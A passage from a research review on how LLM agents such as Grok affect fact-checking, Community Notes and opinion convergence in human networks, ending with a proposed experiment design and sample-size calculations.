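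In Migliarini and colleagues' data, Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread. This may be because Grok had settled the question or because people saw no point in answering a bot. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, found that people who corrected a false claim themselves often received personal insults, while corrections made through Grok received none in the sample. Caramancion warns that tone or audience could explain this difference. Some of the hostility may also have shifted to Grok, since 8% of the exchanges in Mei and colleagues' sample included criticism of it.

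### Partisans and their fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.6 million fact-checking requests made on X to Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI assistant. In a summary of the findings, Rand writes that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. If Republicans and Democrats rely on different assistants, they could come to disagree about which posts are true because their assistants do.

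However, Grok's ratings do not simply favor the user's party. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both assistants were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by LLMs changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split by party, which did not happen with Perplexity. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that people listen less to a model they believe is biased against them. But in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), correct labels from LLMs raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones among both liberals and conservatives.

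When two parties respond differently to a fact-check, the gap between them can narrow or widen. Suppose Republicans rate the accuracy of a false claim at 70 out of 100 and Democrats rate it at 40. If both give a weight of 0.2 to a fact-check that rates the claim at 0, they move to 56 and 32, and the gap falls from 30 points to 24. If only the Republicans respond, the gap falls to 16, but if only the Democrats do, it grows to 38, even though the fact-check is correct and the average belief becomes more accurate.

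### A rule that looks for agreement between opponents

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so the ratings measure agreement across political sides.

In simplified form, the algorithm predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

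r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one end of the range of viewpoints. The note's appeal after the algorithm has accounted for viewpoints is iₙ, and X displays the note if iₙ is high enough. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings and doesn't ask raters which party they support. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice these estimates closely match political left and right.

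In a simple example, μ and iᵤ are zero, left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1. Ninety left-wing raters call a note helpful (1), and ten right-wing raters call it unhelpful (0). The note has 90% approval, but the formula fits these ratings with a score, iₙ, of 0.5 and fₙ of −0.5. The score would be the same with 50 raters on each side. A note that everyone finds helpful scores 1. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

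X applies the rule only to notes that call a post misleading, so it does not display a note confirming a doubted post, even if both sides agree that the post is accurate. Such posts are common. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the study, and X could display none of them.

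### Whether AI notes pass more often

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose Community Notes on X, while people still rate the notes. Volunteers and companies run these systems, and a few systems dominate. X's own team built the largest, the Community Writer, which wrote 52% of the notes that reached the standard for display in June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

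*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared all AI notes with all human notes. Li and Bakker instead ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with the notes people wrote on the same pool of posts.

| Study | Period | AI notes that passed | Human notes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
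| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Across the platform, AI notes pass more often than human notes, but the rates are not directly comparable. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. The Community Writer also skips posts that seem unlikely to earn a successful note, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

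Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Where a post received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, which put the AI notes at a disadvantage. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that passed did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

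The two sides did not respond equally. Li and Bakker estimate the advantage of an AI note, on a rating scale from 0 to 1, as

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

where f is the rater's viewpoint. The advantage is about 0.10 in the centre and also at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.01 at +0.5 on the right. Beyond about +0.55, people preferred human notes. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better across the political spectrum, and their raw averages for left, centre and right support this. Their model suggests that almost all of the advantage comes from the left and centre.

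Training also partly explains why the Community Writer's notes pass the rule. One of its models learned from notes that earlier raters had found helpful, much as the Habermas Machine learned from earlier participants' rankings. This training may make a model good at finding facts that both sides accept, or at avoiding posts on which they would never agree.

### Notes that people and an LLM revise together

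In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which resemble the Habermas Machine more closely. An LLM drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the LLM revises it. De and colleagues found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes passed the rule.

Low participation probably explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while Miller and colleagues say a note effectively needs ten ratings to pass. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Different people therefore judged the later versions, so a higher score does not show that the critics changed their minds.

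The revisions also dealt with facts more than values. The LLM adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. That may be right for fact-checking, but it leaves out the disagreements that a political mediator would have to address.

### Civic consultations

A council could use an LLM to summarise thousands of comments from residents, or to draft positions that most residents might support. The virtual citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine comes closest to a test of this, but it had no comparison assembly.

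As with the Habermas Machine's statements, residents' approval of a summary would not show that their opinions had moved closer together. Community Notes raters can also agree that a note corrects a false statistic about immigration without coming any closer to agreement on how many immigrants to admit.

The display rule selects notes that already appeal to both sides, so X can display more of them without anyone's opinion changing. If AI writers propose twice as many notes and the same share pass, X will display twice as many. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes passing each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. This is a large increase in the supply of agreed corrections, but it doesn't measure how divided X's users are.

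### Choosing when to call on the model

Users decide when to tag Grok, so threads with Grok differ from other threads even before it replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 80% of calls to Grok were replies to existing posts. Mei and colleagues found more fact-checking and arguing when users called Grok deep in a thread.

Suppose Grok has no effect on how threads end, and 20% of heated threads and 80% of calm ones end amicably. If users call on Grok in 60 of 100 heated threads and 10 of 100 calm ones, 29% of the threads with Grok end amicably, compared with 62% of those without it. Grok would appear to make arguments worse, but it would appear to help if users called on it mostly in calm threads.

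Comparing X before and after Grok's arrival avoids this problem but creates another, because there is no version of X without Grok to compare it with over the same period. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on what happened to Community Notes. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the trend of the previous three months. Grok may have replaced some of this work, but other changes on X that spring could also have contributed to the drop. An estimate of Grok's effect on polarisation would have the same problem, and none of these studies measures polarisation across the whole platform.

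In Mei and colleagues' data, Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that tagged it. Researchers could compare what happened next in the answered and unanswered threads, since users had asked for Grok in both. This would be a fair comparison only if chance decided which posts went unanswered. X gave paying users more generous limits, so the two groups of posts probably came from different kinds of people. The comparison would also have to rely on what people posted afterward, and someone who stops arguing may have been persuaded or may have left the conversation for another reason.

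## Mechanisms that could produce the convergence, and how their predictions differ

Researchers who observe a platform can rarely tell whether an LLM agent changed a discussion. A randomised experiment can show that it did, but usually not how. Gaubert and colleagues suggest four ways Grok might have lowered polarisation in their hybrid network. Grok may have written statements that combined both sides, toned down extreme ones, added helpful noise, or complemented people because it represents the subject differently.

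Other experiments suggest five more explanations. Agents may supply facts, pull people towards a position that all copies of a model share, or make one view look like the majority's. The procedure may also work no matter who runs it, or the convergence may be an artefact of the experiment. Several could operate at once, but their predictions differ on, for example, whether a simple bot would do as well and whether people's private opinions change.

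### Combined statements, softer wording and new facts

A combined statement, such as "red meat carries some risk, but small amounts are fine for most people", takes something from each side. An LLM agent can write one only if it has read both sides. In the red meat grid, agents near the border between the two camps should therefore have an effect from the start, and agents deep inside one camp should have none until opposing statements reach them. Hiding one side's messages from an agent should remove the agent's effect, which the other mechanisms do not predict. When Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld some members' opinions from their system, those members agreed less with the resulting statements, which fits this explanation.

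An agent could soften a claim without adding anything from the other side, even where all its neighbours agree. For example, it could turn "red meat gives people cancer" into "eating a lot of red meat may raise the risk of cancer". Gaubert and colleagues' three labels would not capture this change, because both versions answer yes. If people ignore opinions too far from their own, as bounded-confidence models assume, softer wording might still matter a great deal, because it could bring two camps close enough to listen to each other.

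If agents help by supplying facts, opinions should move toward the position the facts support, which may not be the middle. A leaflet with the same facts should work about as well as the agents, as a written list of arguments did in Walter's second experiment. The effect should level off once most people know the facts and be weak on questions about values.

### A shared default and an apparent majority

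Copies of one model tend towards the same position on a topic, so several of them in a group can pull the other members towards it, as the agents with their geometric descriptions seem to have done in Chen and colleagues' tangram game. If this shared default causes the convergence, the group should move towards the model's position wherever its members started. A model that knows the same facts but leans in a different direction should lead the group to a different conclusion, which distinguishes this mechanism from the effect of added facts.

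Agents can also influence people by making a view look popular. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) point out that people conform to how common a view appears to be rather than how common it is. If this explains the convergence, the number of messages should matter more than their quality, and the effect should jump once agents outnumber the other people someone hears from.

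Suppose each person has four neighbours and adopts any view that at least three of them express. Researchers place agents at random in the network, and all the agents express the same view. About 5% of people then have three or more agents as neighbours when agents hold a quarter of the positions, 31% when they hold half, and 74% when they hold three-quarters. People who conform in this way should change what they say more than what they privately think. In the experiments with simulated co-workers, people did change what they said, but the researchers did not test their private views.

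### How random bots helped people solve a colouring game

The noise explanation comes from *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017). Players in networks of 20 each chose green, orange or purple, and the group won when no two connected players had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' colours and could change their own at any time. They had five minutes and earned a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as time passed.

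Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. In a simpler version with two colours, suppose four players in a line are coloured orange, green, green, orange. The middle two clash. If the second player switches to orange, they clash with the first player instead, and if the third switches, they clash with the fourth. Nobody can reduce the number of clashes alone, so players who switch only when it reduces clashes will keep their colours.

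A seemingly pointless switch by the second player can free the group from this local deadlock. It moves the clash to the end of the line, where the first player can remove it by switching to green. The line is then green, orange, green, orange.

To test whether randomness helps in this way, Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the people in most networks with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot took the colour rarest among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones. The experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 sessions.

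All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots that acted randomly 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from the all-human groups.

Only the bots that acted randomly 10% of the time reduced both the number of clashes and the length of deadlocks. Bots that never acted randomly reduced clashes but prolonged deadlocks, and bots that acted randomly 30% of the time had the opposite effect. The 10% bots also led well-connected people to make more moves against their immediate interest, and people at the edge of the network to make fewer.

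The p-value for the successful combination was 0.015. Because the researchers compared nine combinations with the same control groups, a cautious correction would multiply it by nine, to about 0.14. However, a single test across all the conditions was significant (p = 0.024). In 20 further sessions, players knew which of their neighbours were bots, and their solution times did not differ significantly from those of groups that did not know.

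In another condition, three well-connected players had fixed colours, taken from a known solution to the whole network. These groups did not differ significantly from those with 10% random bots. So if a group coordinates better after bots join, noise is not necessarily the reason, since a few fixed points may also help. In simulations, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021, *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*) found that the benefit of randomness also depended on how they built it in and on the population of agents.

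### Simple bots in a search for words

In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) tested simple bots in a task closer to language. Groups of 15 people searched for a secret noun among 20,000. Nouns closer in meaning to the secret noun generally earned more points. In each of 25 rounds, people entered a noun and saw its score, along with their neighbours' latest nouns and scores. For most groups, the researchers made the search harder by raising the scores of nouns close in meaning to a decoy.

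Each group played five games, three of them with two bots in the network. Each bot picked one of its neighbours' latest nouns, and the other bot showed that noun to its own neighbours. One type of bot picked at random, another picked the noun least similar to the rest, and a third picked the most similar. For example, if the neighbours had entered "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", the second type would pick "desk" and the third would pick "cat".

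Across 125 groups, no type of bot improved performance overall. The bot that relayed the most similar noun helped in some of the easier games, including those without a decoy, but it improved only the average guess, not the group's best one. The random bot did not help in any version. Ueshima and colleagues warn that some of their findings could be false positives.

The experiment supports the noise explanation only weakly. Ueshima and colleagues suggest that the successful bot worked by "essentially reducing noise", because the typical nouns it relayed tended to be close to the target. But a bot that relays typical ideas resembles a moderate neighbour more than a random one. The random bot passed on people's real guesses and made no errors of its own, so it is not an exact test of noise either.

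### Does a contested opinion have the same structure?

In the colouring game, everyone wants the same result and a solution always exists. Players fail only because they cannot see enough of the network to find it. People who disagree about immigration may know each other's positions and still want different things. Winning the game also differs from reaching agreement, because each player must end up with a different colour from their neighbours.

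In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary on the experiment, Gächter (2017) notes that people with something to lose locally may refuse to move. Noise can also lead a group to the worse of two stable outcomes. In one such game, two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In models where players occasionally make mistakes, they tend to settle on rabbits, although both would do better with the stag.

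Whether noise could help people agree depends on how they influence each other. In the earlier example of DeGroot averaging, the gap between two people shrinks by 40% each round, so there is no deadlock to break. If each opinion also receives an independent random error with standard deviation σ in every round, the variance of the gap settles at

2σ² / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 3.1σ²

Without the errors, the gap would shrink towards zero. Noise keeps these two people apart.

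Deadlocks are possible under other rules. In the earlier bounded-confidence example, a random shift of 0.8 towards the middle would bring the people at −1 and +1 within range of each other. The red meat grid could also deadlock if everyone picked the most common answer among the statements they saw. With 14 yes statements filling the grid from the top, everyone but one person would see more statements from their own side than from the other, and that person would see a tie. The two camps would therefore hardly move, though enough random choices could shift the border between them.

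Polarisation fell in all three red meat networks, so they were not stuck in this way. The noise explanation also works only if Grok behaved more randomly than the people it replaced. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different model, in which agents were much less varied than people. Players guessed a hidden word one after another. Each player made ten guesses, saw how close each was in meaning to the target, and passed the best one on to the next player.

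In games played only by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37% of the guesses were different words, compared with 86% in games where one person made all 100 guesses. Gemini stayed close to the previous player's best guess in 99% of rounds, however poor that guess was, while people searched more widely when it was poor. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, made the guesses somewhat more varied but did not improve the results. Replacing people with agents like these would reduce the noise in a network.

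### Differences in how people and models represent a subject

People and models may notice different similarities in the same material, or keep and discard different details. If this difference is what helps, groups should do best with some mix of people and models, and mixing two different models should produce at least part of the benefit.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in the word game. The table shows the best score in each round, averaged over all rounds and games.

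| Players | Average best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini and people | 87.8 |

Games played only by people also scored significantly lower than games with Gemini and people. The mixed games were ahead in the early and middle rounds, and the all-human games caught up by the ninth or tenth. This is literally acceleration, but the task scored every guess by its distance from the right answer, and opinions on subjects like immigration are not scored that way.

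The benefit of mixing two models is less certain than the benefit of mixing people and Gemini. The significance tests treat the ten rounds of a game as independent, although each round builds on the last. Even if 80% of the variation in scores came from differences between games, human-Gemini games would still lead mixed-model games by about five standard errors, but mixed-model games would lead games with Gemini alone by about two.

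The story experiment described earlier, in which people kept the man and his key while GPT-4o dropped them, also showed differences in vocabulary. In the revised paper, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found that words such as "dreams", "danced" and "celestial" took hold in the GPT-4o network. People in the hybrid network used a vocabulary between those of the all-human and GPT-4o networks.

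Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity in word use between stories. From the first five rounds to the last five, diversity fell by 0.034 in the GPT-4o network and rose by 0.098 in the hybrid one. Part of this difference could come from mixing two kinds of story. Suppose the average similarity is 0.18 between two stories by people, 0.12 between two by GPT-4o, and 0.05 between one of each. A network with equal numbers of both would have an average similarity of about 0.10, so it would be more diverse than either group alone even if neither people nor GPT-4o changed how they write.

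A larger follow-up, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, suggests that people do change. In experiments with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots, people in hybrid networks produced substantially more diverse stories than people in all-human networks. Combining GPT and Claude in one network gave part of the benefit.

This explanation does not easily explain convergence, because the hybrid story networks ended up more varied. The same differences between people and models would have to produce agreement when the instructions are to seek it. For example, people might keep a statement's main point while a model drops the details that others object to. The red meat scores are in the predicted order, with the hybrid network the least polarised, but two of the three scores come from single runs.

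### The procedure itself

A group may also agree because of the steps it goes through, such as writing down opinions and judging group statements. If these steps cause the convergence, a human mediator should do as well as an LLM, and changing the model should make no difference as long as the statements are good enough. In the Habermas Machine team's experiment with human mediators, opinions converged to a similar degree when the group preferred the human's statement.

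In the red meat experiment, people in the all-human and hybrid networks followed the same steps. Those steps could explain why polarisation fell in both, but not why it fell further in one of them.

### Artefacts

An artefact is a change in a measurement that does not reflect a change in what people think. One source is demand effects, in which participants give the response they think the researchers hope for or the one an instruction asks for. Gaubert and colleagues asked everyone to choose what the group would accept, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference between the hybrid and all-human networks, unless Grok follows such instructions more closely than people do. The wording had a large effect on Grok's networks, but nobody has measured its effect on people.

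Regression to the mean is another source. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, so people who give them tend to answer less extremely the next time. If answers have the same mean μ and the same spread on both occasions, and r is the correlation between the two, then people who first answer x give an average second answer of about

μ + r(x − μ)

If people answer the same question twice on a seven-point scale, with a mean of 4 and a correlation of 0.8 between their two answers, those who first answered 7 will average 6.4 the second time, and those who first answered 1 will average 1.6. Regression to the mean narrows the gap between them from 6 points to 4.8, although nobody has heard an argument. A randomly assigned control group shows the same narrowing, so researchers can subtract it. Without a control group, they may mistake it for depolarisation.

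The red meat grid has a similar one-way drift. All its starting statements took a side, so the polarisation index began at nearly its highest possible value and had little room to do anything but fall. Neutral statements add to this. Suppose each rewriting has a 10% chance of turning a one-sided statement neutral, and neutral statements stay neutral. After eight rounds, 43% of statements still take a side, and the index is about

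0.43 − (0.12 × 0.43)² ≈ 0.43

That is close to the all-human network's final score of 0.45, without anyone having influenced anyone else.

Drift of this kind cannot easily explain the hybrid network run, where something favoured the positive side. The network ended with either 18 or seven positive statements and no negative ones. Only 14 were positive at the start, so drift towards neutral could not have produced 18. If drift had instead left seven one-sided statements at random, the chance that all seven were positive would be less than 1%.

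### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each mechanism should do if it works alone. The entries are inferences from the definitions above, not experimental results.

| Mechanism | Would a bot without language work as well? | Does the effect grow steadily with more agents? | Does the average move towards the model's view? | Do private opinions change? | Does the effect last once agents leave? |
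|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined statements | No | No, it levels off once both camps have seen them | No, if they are balanced | Possibly | While people keep using the statements |
| Softer wording | Partly, by cutting strong words | Yes | Only if the model is neutral | Little | It fades as people return to their own words |
| New facts | Yes, if it posts the same facts | No, it levels off once people know them | If the facts support that view | Yes | Yes |
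| Shared default | Yes, if it repeats one position | Yes, among the people | Yes | Partly | It fades |
| Apparent majority | Yes | No, it jumps at a threshold | If the agents express that view | Little | No |
| Random variation | Yes | No, too much does harm | No | Unclear | Yes, if the group has reached a stable outcome |
| Different representations | No | No, it peaks in a mixed group | No | Possibly | If people keep the new ideas |
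| Procedure | Yes, if it can run the steps | No, one organiser is enough | No | Possibly | As long as with a human organiser |
| Artefacts | Often | If the score counts agents' statements | Only by accident | No | No |

Most of these experiments ended with the agents still present, so the last column is largely untested for opinions. Youngblood and colleagues describe a problem-solving experiment in which researchers placed three AI agents among the first generation of players. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it survived through four later generations made up only of people. Those players had a reason to keep the strategy because it worked, but people who adopted an opinion to fit in with agents would have no similar reason to keep it once the agents had gone.

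### Which explanations the evidence weakens

Random variation now looks the least likely explanation, although nobody has tested a deliberately random bot in an opinion network. Added facts probably weren't the main cause of the Habermas Machine's results, because the system wrote its statements from the members' own opinions. In Alsobay and colleagues' groups, GPT-4o brought out more facts without improving decisions. Added facts are still a plausible explanation for the red meat network, where Grok often cited health authorities.

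The strongest evidence for a shared default comes from the tangram game, but an apparent majority could explain some of the same results. On Chen and colleagues' per-head scale, the agents' contribution to the surviving ideas was about 36% when they made up a third of the group, and the published ratios imply at least 75% when they made up half. This jump looks more like a threshold than a steady pull, though each figure comes from a single group. The Habermas Machine data are evidence against a simple form of conformity, because people who read more statements leaning towards the majority did not move towards it significantly more often.

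No experiment has separated the effect of softer wording from that of combined statements. An LLM looking for common ground can do both in one sentence, and a group's approval of that sentence does not show which persuaded people. The effect of different representations is also untested on contested opinions. The evidence for it comes from word games and stories.

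## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict different results when something else writes half of the statements in a network, so a single experiment could test several of them if it changes only the source of those statements. The design proposed here builds on Gaubert and colleagues' grid of 25 positions and eight rounds, in which a new person takes each turn.

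### Six kinds of network

Before a network starts, the software randomly picks half of its 200 turns as test turns, 12 or 13 in each round. People take the other 100 turns in every network, and the researchers score only those people. The researchers ask them to choose the statement closest to their own view and rewrite it to fit that view. Gaubert and colleagues instead asked what the group would accept, which rewards neutral wording regardless of what anyone thinks.

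| Arm | Who or what takes the test turns |
|---|---|
| People only | More people with the same instructions |
| Opinion agents | LLM agents told to give their own opinion |
| Bridging agents | LLM agents told to write something both sides could accept |
| Random bots | A program that copies one of the visible statements at random |
| Briefed people | People with the bridging agents' instructions and information |
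| Replayed text | Statements that bridging agents wrote earlier for another network |

Comparing bridging agents with people shows whether the agents have an effect, but not why. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) shows how much other control arms can add. In its game, people in networks of 16 chose whether to pay to help their neighbours. The share who cooperated fell from 65% to 36% without bots, but rose from 60% to 79% with bots that offered people the chance to cut ties with uncooperative neighbours.

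When bots offered people changes of partner at random, cooperation stayed at about 67%. Random offers were therefore enough to produce about 30 of the 48 points by which the two changes differ, so the bots' strategy does not explain the whole difference.

Comparing the bridging agents with the briefed people provides a similar check, because the briefed people get the extra information that only Grok had in the original experiment. If the briefed people do as well as the agents, the effect comes from the instructions and information rather than the language model.

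Opinion agents have the same knowledge and writing style as bridging agents but aren't told to look for common ground. If both kinds of agent bring people equally close together, added facts or a shared default are more likely explanations than bridging.

To test whether an agent has to read the discussion, researchers could replay statements from earlier agents. They would pair each new network with an earlier one that had bridging agents, and insert those agents' statements at the same positions and in the same rounds. The statements would keep their length, tone and balance but could not respond to the new group. If they helped the group agree as much as live agents do, then facts, softer wording or a ready-made compromise would be enough to produce the effect.

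Random bots add noise and make some statements disappear by chance. They show how much convergence can happen without any new writing. Using random bots for half of all turns may be too much, so some networks should use them for only 10%.

None of these arms separates the effect of softer wording from the effect of combining statements from both sides. If bridging agents work, a follow-up could instruct some agents only to soften a statement and others to add a point from the other side without softening the original claim.

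People should also see the same amount of text from the test turns in every arm. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, did this in a simulated social network of LLM agents only. They compared one account that pushed an opinion with four such accounts. After the first round, each ordinary agent saw exactly one pushed post per round in both conditions. With exposure equal, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one.

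On the grid, the fixed number of test turns equalises the number of statements. Researchers would still need to limit the length of each statement, because people in the Habermas Machine experiments tended to favour longer ones.

### Varying the agents and the topic

Experiments should randomise both how many agents each network has and where they are placed. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) credits this two-step method to Hudgens and Halloran (2008). Researchers first randomly assign each group a proportion of members to treat, then choose those members at random. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, explain that randomisation matters because connected people tend to be alike and to experience the same events, so their opinions can move together even if they don't influence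 each other.

Agents could take 12.5%, 33%, 50% or 75% of turns, the proportions that Chen and colleagues used. The lowest is useful for finding indirect effects because many people will see no agent's statement in a given round. Someone with four neighbours has a 59% chance of seeing none at 12.5%, compared with 6% at 50%. If these people also converge more than people in all-human networks, the agents' influence must have reached them through others. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning experiments that estimate both direct and indirect effects.

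A single experiment could test whether labelling the agents, the choice of model and the topic each matter. Two versions of each factor give eight combinations, and six networks per combination make 48 networks. Each version appears in 24 networks, so all 48 contribute to each of the three comparisons. But 48 networks are too few to show reliably whether labels matter more for one model than for another, because detecting such an interaction takes four times as many networks as detecting a main effect of the same size.

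The model should lean towards "yes" on one topic and "no" on the other. To find suitable topics, the researchers can run each model alone on evenly balanced statements instead of asking for its opinion, which may not match the bias in its edits. Steering is then

S = d × (m₈ − m₀)

Here m₀ is the network's starting average, m₈ is the average of the people's statements after eight rounds, and d is +1 if the model leans towards "yes" and −1 if it leans towards "no". Usman and Williamson used the same kind of score and reversed the direction of the pushed opinion in half of their trials.

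Suppose the model leans towards "yes" on one topic and "no" on the other. If the average opinion rises by 0.2 on both, the steering scores are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out, so people have drifted towards "yes" regardless of the model's leaning. If the average rises by 0.2 on the first topic and falls by 0.2 on the second, both scores are +0.2 and people have followed the model. The researchers should subtract the shift in people-only networks, because people may also move for other reasons.

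The evidence could produce the same pattern if it favours the model's side on both topics. Testing two models that lean in opposite directions on one topic would settle this, because the evidence is the same for both. Half of the networks should also start with a "no" majority, so that the researchers can distinguish the model's influence from that of the initial majority.

### What to measure

Researchers should survey people's opinions privately a few days before the experiment, immediately after their turn, and about four weeks later. The first survey should include other topics, because people who have just stated a view may feel they have to defend it. The last should look unrelated to the experiment, as Walter's follow-up did.

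All scores exclude the test turns, which removes the agents' own statements but leaves fewer statements to score when agents take more turns. The usual variance formula, which divides by n, then gives values that are too low, by about 17% on average for six independent opinions and 4% for 25. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this.

An LLM should not be the only judge of which side a statement takes. In an early test by Usman and Williamson, two LLM judges agreed on only 43.6% of labels and disagreed about which way the treatment had moved opinions. Participants could instead mark where their own statements fall on a scale, and human raters could check a sample without knowing which experimental arm each statement came from.

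To test whether agents speed up agreement, the researchers need to compare the arms in every round, not just at the end.

The agents then leave, and people with the ordinary instructions take every turn for four more rounds. If all the statements on one side have disappeared, the network could stay united simply because nobody sees an opposing view. Before round nine, the researchers should put six of the original "yes" statements and six of the original "no" statements back into random positions, both in these networks and in the people-only ones. If the agents' effect lasts, the networks that had agents will still be less polarised than the people-only networks after round 12. These extra rounds add 100 people per network, so they should be run only for the people-only and bridging arms.

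### How many networks

The number of networks needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same kind of network, and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.25, the gap between the all-human and hybrid red meat networks, then n is 22.6, which rounds up to 23 networks per arm.

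A people-only network needs 200 people, so that arm needs 4,600. The briefed-people arm also needs 4,600, and each arm in which agents take half the turns needs 2,300. All six arms together need 18,400 people. If each person takes 15 minutes and earns $9 an hour, the rate Gaubert and colleagues paid, wages come to about $41,000. For comparison, Shiiku and colleagues recruited 625 people for a single all-human story network of 25 rounds.

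The standard deviation of 0.3 is the least certain number because it comes from networks made up only of Grok. Networks that include people might vary more or less, and scoring only half of the positions will probably add some variation.

| Standard deviation between runs | Networks per arm | People in the people-only arm | People in a half-and-half arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
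| 0.3 | 23 | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 8,200 | 4,100 |

A pilot would help, but it would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If eight people-only networks had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate would run from about 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers should therefore update the estimate as the main experiment proceeds, without looking at the differences between arms. Eight networks per arm, the number Shirado and Christakis used, would be too few. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 or more.

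Testing several explanations also raises the chance of a false positive. Parisi and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of planned comparisons. With five comparisons, the level falls to 1% and each arm needs 34 networks, or 27,200 people in total.

Private opinions need a separate calculation, since each person reads only three to five statements and may hardly change their mind. An arm of 23 networks, each with 100 scored people, has 2,300 private answers. If 2% of the variation lies between networks, those answers provide as much information as about 770 independent people. The experiment could then detect a difference in average opinion between arms of about 0.14 standard deviations. It could therefore detect an effect as large as that of the single open conversation in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment (0.36), but not one as small as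 that of eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034).

### Cheaper versions

In a four-by-four grid, a statement can travel between opposite corners in six rounds, so a people-only network needs 96 people instead of the 200 needed for a five-by-five grid. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.3, an arm of 23 networks would need 2,208 people. But averages over fewer positions usually vary more. If the standard deviation rises by a factor of √(25/16), to 0.375, the arm needs 36 networks and 3,456 people, still about a quarter fewer than with the larger grid.

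Using the same people for several topics could further reduce the number of people needed. Suppose each person takes one turn in each of four networks, all in the same arm but on different topics. If the four results have a correlation of 0.2, together they provide as much information as 2.5 independent networks. Ten such sets of four would be enough, so the people-only arm would need 2,000 people instead of 4,600. The result would be an average over the four topics, with too little data to measure the effect on each one.

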